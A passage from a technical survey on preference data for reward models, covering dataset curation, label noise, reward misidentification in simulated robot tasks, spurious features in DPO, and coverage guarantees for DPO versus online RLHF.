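For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, many labeled by language models, from more than 40 public sources. In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, but the resulting model did no better than the seed model. Adding more curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

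The curation ran in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labeled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the team found pairs that the current reward model got wrong and drew similar ones from the unchecked pool for the next. The second stage extended the curation to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with the trained reward models and used language models to judge many of the others again.

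A smaller experiment compared three ways for people to check labels. The seed model scored 71.0 on average.

| What the human checkers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of the data, and scores from the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. A second quick opinion seems to be worth about as little as the first. It helped to give people the means to find out which answer was correct.

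How much curation helps also depends on the source of the pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard pairs whose labels it disagreed with. For pairs from Quora, a loosely moderated question-and-answer site, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69% to 85%. For StackExchange pairs, accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a mixture of public datasets, which probably needed more cleaning.

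The two teams disagree about what the discarded pairs are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues treat them as mistakes. They swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added them back to the training data, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a model on discarded StackExchange pairs without swapping them, and it got only 16% of RewardBench right. Reversing its choices would give 84%, about the same as a model trained on the pairs the filter kept. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the discarded pairs reflect genuine but opposite preferences, and that filtering merely trains the new model to reproduce the filter's preferences.

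Neither result shows whether the discarded labels were accidental or reflected real differences of opinion. The filter discards exactly the pairs whose labels contradict it, so a model trained on those pairs learns the reverse of the filter's judgments. This would happen whether the labels were all accidental or all considered opinions. Distinguishing the two would require new votes on the discarded pairs from the same kind of voters, because real differences of opinion would persist in a second vote and accidental labels mostly would not.

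### Noise, criteria and missing information

There are at least three reasons why millions of extra pairs might not help, and they call for different remedies.

The labels may be noisy. Suppose a person would choose answer A with probability $p$, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the dataset records the opposite choice by accident. The recorded probability $p'$ then satisfies

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

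As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the preferred answer stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. For two closely matched answers, detecting the smaller margin takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or roughly six times as many when 30% of them are wrong. Collecting more labels therefore overcomes this kind of noise. Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping 30% of the labels in their four datasets. In 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy. Its predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies.

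By the same formula, 12 million pairs with 30% random errors are worth nearly 2 million clean ones. Random error can't explain why the uncurated Skywork pairs added nothing, unless their labels were close to random. It also doesn't explain the flat curves in *WorldPM* well. A lead of 11 votes should be less accidental than a lead of one or two, but models trained on pairs with large leads predicted Arena votes about as well (62.5%) as models trained on pairs with small leads (63.1%).

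More data doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern, because it repeats the pattern. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot answers, using an AI classifier to judge each answer by the user's next message. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The team found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where refusing was right, but fell from 97% to 72% on pairs where answering was right. Ten times as many conversations would have contained roughly ten times as many of these complaints.

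Annotators may also label carefully but by different criteria. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares the traits that annotators favor in several public datasets. Annotators in two of them preferred polite answers, but Arena voters favored neither polite nor less harmful answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that even annotators who share the same values may disagree because they understand a word like "helpful" differently. A reward model trained on a mixture of such labels learns a compromise, and more data in the same proportions only makes that compromise more precise.

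In an October 2026 experiment described in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues found that a small reward model did better when trained on 45,000 human-labeled pairs from Arena than on the same pairs plus 110,000 labeled by Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. All the pairs came from one pool of conversations, so the main difference was who labeled them. The team then weighted each pair individually, adjusting the weights so that the trained model did well on a small, trusted set of examples. With these weights, the model did better on the combined data than on the human-labeled pairs alone.

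They also applied the method to science, mathematics and programming questions. Training on all 155,577 human-labeled Arena pairs gave a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing. Weighting the same pairs lowered it to 0.557. The pairs already contained much of the useful information, but equal weighting had obscured it. The trusted set, here 6,796 pairs, supplied the missing definition of what the reward should capture.

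Driss and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear regression. In their setup, labels are correct on half of the possible inputs and off by an amount $\delta$ on the other half. A model trains on $n$ of these labels and then on a small set of correct ones. Even as $n$ goes to infinity, its expected error stays above a constant times $\delta^2$. If the small set is instead used to choose which of the $n$ examples to train on, the error goes to zero. The theorem covers a specially constructed family of problems, and the selection works because half of the labels are right.

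The third possibility is that new pairs repeat information already in the old ones. Variety in topic made surprisingly little difference in *WorldPM*, where a model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on all of StackExchange. Variety in people may matter more. Peng and colleagues built two series of datasets, matched in size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The data from more users produced better reward models at every size. But each user also brings their own questions, so the benefit may come from more varied conversations rather than more varied judges. Accuracy in this study also rose with the amount of data, which fits the *WorldPM* results because the test consisted largely of pairs with a factually correct answer.

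Pairs can also be built to carry new information. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on only 82,000 pairs, some of which set a bad answer from a stronger language model against a good answer from a weaker one. The stronger model's answer might be bad because, for example, it answers a slightly altered question. In ordinary data the stronger model usually writes the better answer, so a reward model can rely on recognizing its polish, but that shortcut fails on these pairs.

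### Why a high benchmark score is weak evidence

Most of the results above are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of preference pairs. A high score doesn't show that the data identified the reward, because a wrong reward can fit the same list, as it did with Hwang and colleagues' robot arms.

RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, shows the problem by varying style separately from correctness. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate formatting, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate formatting.

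| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma (27B) | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (70B) | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| WildReward (8B) | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, 26 million pairs) | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model gets 94% of RewardBench right, but it usually scores the wrong answer higher when that answer has fancier formatting. WildReward has the lowest RewardBench score of the four but does better on the hard pairs than either of the older models. The last row is good evidence that curated data at scale can reduce the influence of style, but it provides no evidence about features that no benchmark varies.

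Pairwise accuracy also barely reflects errors on the rare answers that optimization favors. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model mistakenly score it above every answer without the flaw. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so fixing the mistake would raise accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But if the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, its pick will have the flaw 63% of the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm in training and others do a lot. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

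In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out a justification before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The team then trained the same policy with each model. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though its reward kept rising.

The two reward models' justifications differed far more than their choices. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasoning that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. The evidence for the proposed explanation is weak because it comes from only two reward models, another AI model graded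 the justifications, and a written justification need not be the real cause of a choice. The results still show that nearly equal accuracy can go with very different policies.

Further training on labels alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on that benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with mismatched reasoning also grew, from 40% to 47%. When Lai, Huang and colleagues rewarded the model only if both its choice and its reasoning matched the reference, that share fell to 29%, with accuracy at 76.3%. The policies trained with these reward models also improved. Both methods used the same labels, but the second added information about why one answer was better.

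## Three simulated robot tasks

A chatbot's reward model can do well on test pairs and still produce a bad policy, as in the comparison by Lai and colleagues. The cause is hard to find because nobody can write down the reward the model should have learned. It is easier to find with a simulated robot, whose true reward is a formula over a few dozen measurements, such as positions and forces. Researchers can see which measurements a learned reward depends on and check them against the formula. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three such tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learned rewards predicted new comparisons with 93% to 98% accuracy, but robots trained on them did far worse than robots trained on the true reward.

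In the reaching task, an arm with two joints should bring its tip to a target. The true reward is

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{tip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the force applied at the joints, so the arm should get close without using more force than it needs. In the feeding task, a robot carries pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and its reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, on where the food ends up and on how gently the robot moves. In the itch-scratching task, the robot must touch a spot on a person's arm, move the point of contact by more than a minimum distance and press no harder than a set limit.

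Tien and colleagues also used the true reward to generate the labels. They trained a good policy on that reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. The resulting robot paths, or trajectories, ranged from expert to aimless. The team compared every pair of trajectories and labeled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. Forty trajectories gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326.

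The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests. It has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories. Because the labels contain no errors, the 52,326 comparisons are equivalent to a single ranking of 324 trajectories, which can be stored in about 2,240 bits. Ten times as many comparisons made in this way would need about 1,020 trajectories.

### Accurate rewards, failing robots

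The team used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a small neural network to the comparisons, then trained a policy for a million steps with the network's output as the reward. They trained a second policy on the true reward. The table shows the results for the largest dataset. Each pair of figures gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, followed by the result for the policy trained on the true reward.

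| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

A policy can do badly because its reward is wrong or because training failed to find the behavior that the reward favors. If training alone were at fault, the good policy would have earned more learned reward than the bad one. The learned-reward column shows that it earned less in all three tasks, so better optimization of the learned reward would not have favored it.

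In a fourth simulation, a running robot called HalfCheetah, more comparisons made the learned reward roughly right, but the optimizer still failed to find a good policy. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again scored the worse policy higher, 1,608 to 1,101. With 52,326, it scored the good policy higher, 816 to 191, but training still reached only 33% success, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues think more data improved the learned reward here because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

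In the three main tasks, more data raised test accuracy every time, but its effect on the robots varied.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Feeding improved a great deal with more data, and ten times as much would probably improve it further. Itch scratching hardly improved. For reaching, the success rate rose slightly, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest.

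### Behind the patient's head

The feeding failure is the easiest to explain. Let $y$ be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, with zero at the mouth and negative values in front of it. The true reward falls as the distance $|y|$ grows, so it contains a term like $-|y|$. Most training trajectories approach from the front, where $y$ is negative and $-|y|$ equals $y$. A reward that increases with $y$ therefore predicts nearly all the labels correctly.

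The two rewards differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth. The distance term scores a spoon 20 centimeters behind the mouth the same as one 20 centimeters in front, while the signed version scores it higher than a spoon at the mouth. Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input, and found that it kept rising with $y$ where it should have started to fall. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon toward the head and then behind it. The same reward correctly ranked feeding the patient above spilling the food, which is the kind of choice the test pairs contained.

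In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network had given speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected comparisons at ordinary speeds, but spinning produced speeds far outside the training data, where the small weight added up to a large reward. The itch-scratching robot swung the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the network had put too much weight on the movement of two joints.

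### What the experimenters varied

Eight of the 13 inputs in the reaching task do not affect the true reward. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in. But removing distractors did not help in the feeding task. The misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward, but the network had learned to use it incorrectly.

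They also tried several kinds of imperfect labeler. One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, one gave less weight to early events, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one made mistakes 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high in these experiments while the policies became much worse. With the Bradley-Terry labeler, more data even seemed to hurt, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. This is odd, since random errors should average out as labels accumulate. With so few training runs, chance could partly explain this.

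A distance measure between rewards helps explain why accuracy did not reveal the problem. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 versus 0.165). But it was farther from the true reward on the states that the trained robots visited (0.164 versus 0.130).

Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model did the most obvious damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. The robot did not need to observe the food itself, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without doing so. In this task, the labels reflected information about the food that the reward model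 lacked, but in other cases the human evaluator has only a partial view.

Larger networks steadily improved performance on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On the reaching task, performance improved at first but declined as the network grew further. On the smallest datasets, larger networks did worse.

In the itch-scratching task, more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all left the robot unable to scratch. The network had every measurement it needed, including those from the previous moment, but it had to combine them into a rule about contact, movement and force. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input, "scratched", that indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratching motion.

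Two further experiments tried to deal with the robot's drift away from the training data. In one, the team trained a classifier to distinguish states in the training data from states the robot visited, and used it to estimate the KL divergence between them. They subtracted this estimate from the learned reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10. Performance got worse, apparently because the robot learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well. This is weak evidence against the KL penalty in language-model training, because developers calculate that penalty directly from the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give to each answer.

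In the other experiment, Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed low. This is surprising, because a robot that reaches behind the head should generate the comparisons that the original data lacked. Wolf and colleagues did something similar with language models and found that it largely prevented overoptimization. One difference is that they trained a new reward model in each round, while Tien and colleagues kept adjusting the old one, which may have made its early mistakes harder to undo. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it is too small to establish why the new comparisons failed to help.

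### Missing evidence or a biased learner?

The true reward is strictly unidentified only if some wrong reward predicts the labels equally well, and the learned rewards in these tasks did not. The true reward generated the labels without error, so it gets every training comparison right. The learned rewards got 95.4% right for reaching and itch scratching, and 98.7% for feeding. For reaching, about 2,400 comparisons in the largest dataset therefore contradict the learned reward. Many of them may involve trajectories of almost equal value, which have little effect on the fit, but they still contain information about the true reward that the network failed to use.

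Tien and colleagues also found that removing the distractors from the reaching task slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some signal against relying on them. If the distractors had been perfect substitutes for the relevant inputs, removing them would not have changed accuracy.

The "scratched" input supports the same conclusion. It can be calculated from measurements the network already had, so it adds no information about which reward is right and only makes that reward easier to find. In the feeding task, the reward model that reached 97% success was probably larger than the one that reached 60% in the main experiment, judging by the distribution shifts that Tien and colleagues report for different network sizes. If so, the same 52,326 comparisons were enough for a larger network.

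The failure is therefore best described as a bias in the learner that sparse data leave uncorrected. Neural networks tend to find simple rules first, and a simple rule that fails only behind the head is barely penalized in training when few trajectories go there. More data of the same kind can help, but only slowly, because random actions take the spoon to the wrong side only occasionally. The cube tasks of Hwang and colleagues are closer to strict non-identification, because size and color always went together within a task. Stated reasons helped there even when they accompanied only a quarter of the comparisons. Accuracy on the picking task with swapped colors was then 78%, still far above the standard method's.

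### Ten times the data in a grid world

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study how much more data is needed when the relevant evidence is present but rare. In three of them, an agent should carry a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. At most a tenth of the recorded trajectories had low returns, so there were few examples of an agent standing still in the wrong place.

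The standard method sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the still water. On the version with lava in the agent's way, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' method averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. It keeps a ranked list of trajectories and next adds the one whose position would reveal the most about the reward. A few human answers place the new trajectory in the list, and its position then implies comparisons with all the others.

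The statistical evidence for the improvement is modest. In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed with the new method and 6 of 25 with the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). In the test of data size, the standard method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to match the new method's consistency. The new method used 300 human answers, 150 for the initial comparisons and 150 for ranking. More of the same data did fix the problem in this case, but it took five times as many answers as choosing the trajectories well.

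### The same effect in language models

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask whether unlimited data would remove a spurious feature from a policy trained with DPO. Their theory covers rewards that are a weighted sum of features, at a stage when the differences in reward are still small. A version with two features shows how it works. For each comparison, take the winner's quality minus the loser's, and do the same for the spurious feature. Scale both differences so that their average square is 1. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ be their averages and $\rho$ the average of their product. With unlimited data, the fitted reward gives the spurious feature the weight

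$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_q)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight is generally not zero. An important exception is when $\mu_s = \rho\,\mu_q$. This happens when people follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge by quality alone, because the spurious feature is then correlated with winning only through its correlation with quality. In that case unlimited data removes the spurious weight, in agreement with the theorem by Zhu and colleagues. A lasting weight requires a further condition, such as a feature that helps predict the winner even among pairs with the same difference in quality, as emojis would if someone had added them mainly to the winning answers, or a model that cannot express the true reward.

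*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* (2026) reports an experiment in which more data did not fix the problem. A neural network learned from artificial features whose correlation with quality reversed in the test. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties between equally good options, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

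They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. In training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% without lowering accuracy on the similar data. The same number of ties with little contrast in those details raised it only to 77%, so the improvement depended on the content of the extra pairs as well as their number. This experiment did not vary the number of ordinary comparisons, so the evidence that adding more of them fails to fix the problem comes from the smaller network.

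In later work, Moya and colleagues used the trained model to select the most useful ties. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both options the same reward, so they chose ties with the largest difference in predicted reward. On a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 75% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always the better one and usually had more emojis in training. When the emoji correlation was reversed, accuracy was 68% with selected ties and 59% with random ones.

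In both experiments, the researchers had pairs they knew were nearly equal in quality. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are nearly equal. If the judge mistakes an answer that looks good for one that is good, the ties will contain the same mistake.

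## Coverage in fixed preference datasets

The feeding robot failed in positions that were rare in its training data. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. A standard way to measure this problem there is to compare how often a policy produces an output with how often the data contain it.

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the process behind the dataset produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the worst-case ratio

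$$\kappa(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

If a policy gives some answer 30% of the time and the data process produces it 1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 30. If the policy gives an answer that the data process never produces, the coefficient is infinite.

The coefficient limits how much an error can grow between the dataset and the policy. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in the fitted reward. Then

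$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, e^2\right] \le \kappa(\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2].$$

If a reward has a mean squared error of 0.01 on answers from the process that generated the data, its mean squared error is at most 0.3 on answers from a policy with a coverage coefficient of 30. Tests on held-out comparisons measure only the first error.

Guarantees differ in how many policies the data must cover. Global coverage requires one finite bound to hold for every possible policy. Because one possible policy is to always give the rarest answer, the global coefficient is one divided by that answer's probability. For a language model, a 100-word answer in which each word had a probability of one half would already push the coefficient above $10^{30}$. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy, and single-policy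 coverage requires one only for the best policy.

### An answer nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The dataset compares only A and B, and A wins 80% of the time. The reference policy gives C with probability 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With a penalty weight $\tau$ of 1, DPO fits these data perfectly when

$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right) = 0.8.$$

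The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves $\pi(A)/\pi(B) = 4$. The probability of C does not appear in this condition, so very different policies satisfy it.

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Second policy | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 4 | 6.7 |

A million more comparisons of A and B would give a more precise estimate of the ratio but still wouldn't distinguish the two policies. An explicit KL penalty does distinguish them. Among all the policies with the right ratio, the one closest to the reference policy gives C with probability 0.0012, almost the same as before training. DPO's derivation starts from an objective that includes this penalty, but the DPO loss only evaluates the policy on answers in the dataset, so the penalty doesn't constrain the probability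 of C.

Training with a separate reward model has the same gap in the data. The reward model must assign C a reward, but the comparisons don't determine what it should be. The penalty limits the consequences, though. If C's reward came out 3 higher than A's, the trained policy would produce C about 3% of the time. For the policy to produce C 98% of the time, C's reward would have to be more than 10 higher than A's.

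The penalty provides no evidence about C's quality. If C were much better than A, a policy that stayed near the reference would miss it.

### Why DPO needs more coverage

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that both DPO and standard RLHF need a dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and answers uniformly, which they call extremely hard to achieve. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two methods have different coverage requirements. They call standard RLHF "online" because it samples new answers from the policy during training, though the human labels still come from a fixed dataset.

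In their theorems, Song and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward $r^*$, that the answers in the dataset come from the reference policy, and that the fitted reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on answers from that policy. For DPO, the fitted reward is the one implied by the trained policy's probabilities. They measure performance by $J(\pi)$, the average true reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

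Without global coverage, these assumptions guarantee nothing for DPO. The proof uses three answers, and the reference policy gives only the first two. The best policy splits its probability between those two. Multiplying both probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\tau}$ and moving the remainder to the third answer makes the implied rewards of the first two too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which the assumptions allow. Since the error is the same for both, the policy still predicts every comparison between them correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, about 63% of the probability moves to the third answer. The reference policy never gives that answer, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity.

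With global coverage, DPO's loss in $J$ is at most a constant times $\kappa_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For online RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes the fitted reward $\hat r$ minus the penalty, so it does at least as well on that objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty:

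$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

The two average rewards differ by at most $2R$, so the KL divergence is at most $2R/\tau$. Local coverage within that distance is then enough to bound the loss by a constant times $\kappa_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Both positive results rest on one inequality. The trained policy scores at least as well as the best policy $\pi^*$ on the fitted objective, and the KL terms cancel, which gives

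$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^* - \hat r].$$

The right-hand side contains the reward errors on answers from the two policies, but the data only control errors on answers from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient relates these two sets of errors. Online RLHF keeps the trained policy within a known distance of the reference policy, so the data only need to cover policies within that distance. DPO can produce any policy that fits the comparisons, including one outside that distance.

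In the A, B, C example, the local coefficient is about 60 for policies within a KL divergence of 0.19 and about 220 within 1. The global coefficient is 1,000.

The separation is weaker in practice than it looks. The counterexample shows that a disastrous policy can fit the data, but not that gradient descent from the reference policy would find it. The infinite loss comes from the penalty term, because the true reward is bounded. Language models give every answer some probability, so their global coefficient is finite, though usually far too large for the bound to be informative. The local coefficient can also be very large. For example, with rewards between −5 and 5 and $\tau = 0.05$, the theorem requires coverage of every policy within a KL divergence of 200.

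### A penalty that needs no labels

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It computes the ordinary DPO loss on the labeled pairs. It also samples new answers from the current policy to estimate and penalize that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The new answers don't need labels, so HyPO uses the same human judgments as DPO.

They tested both methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three training runs.

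| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL divergence clearly fell for both models. Win rate clearly rose for the larger model, but the smaller model's gain could be due to chance. On general chat, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO raised the win rate to 30.7% and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 8.09.

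These gains required no extra comparisons. However, HyPO had a lower win rate on summaries than standard reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online RLHF and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

### Ranking answers by their lowest plausible reward

A KL penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike, whether or not the data support them. A pessimistic estimate instead penalizes an answer according to how uncertain its reward is.

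Suppose the dataset now contains many comparisons of A and B, with A winning 80% of them, and one comparison of B and C. C is actually exactly as good as B, so it has a 50% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward the model allows, because C has never lost. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer then gives C, whose true reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, lower than A's. The average loss is therefore about 0.69, however many times people compare A and B.

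A pessimistic estimate scores each answer by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. A's score is close to 1.39 above B's. C's is far below B's, because even an answer that loses 95% of its comparisons has a 5% chance of winning a single one. The policy therefore gives A, even though the same data mislead the plain estimate.

Zhu and colleagues define the general version for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ features. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights, $\Theta$ the set of weights that are plausible given $n$ comparisons, and $\phi_\pi$ the average features of a policy's answers. Leaving out a small regularization term, the pessimistic value of the policy is

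$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\, \theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v) \;=\; \hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; w\,\lVert \phi_\pi - v \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The width $w$ shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction, so the last term is large for policies whose answers lie in directions the comparisons barely covered.

The vector $v$ is included because comparisons only reveal differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first feature, which is the same in both. With $v = 0$, the uncertainty of both answers is therefore unbounded, even if people have compared them thousands of times. Setting $v$ to one answer's features cancels the shared part.

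Maximizing the pessimistic value gives a policy whose loss is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{d/n}\;\lVert \phi_{\pi^*} - v\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

This bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but not on how well they cover other answers, because the estimate lowers the scores of poorly covered answers. Zhu and colleagues also prove that when the data cover the best policy's features to a given degree, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

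Pessimism cannot find a good answer that the data barely cover, and it is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can compute the network's set of plausible rewards exactly. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as an approximation to pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Song and colleagues doubt that the approximation is good enough. They conjecture that online RLHF with a KL penalty would fail if the data covered only the best policy, because a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference policy can still give some answers exponentially more often than the reference policy does.

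### Rare answers and missing ones

More comparisons of the same kind can help if coverage is poor, but not if it is zero. Suppose the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, and each is C with probability $p$. Then a pair compares C with another answer with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Probability of C per draw | Pairs that compare C with another answer | Labels needed for about 100 such pairs |
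|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 560 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 50,000 |
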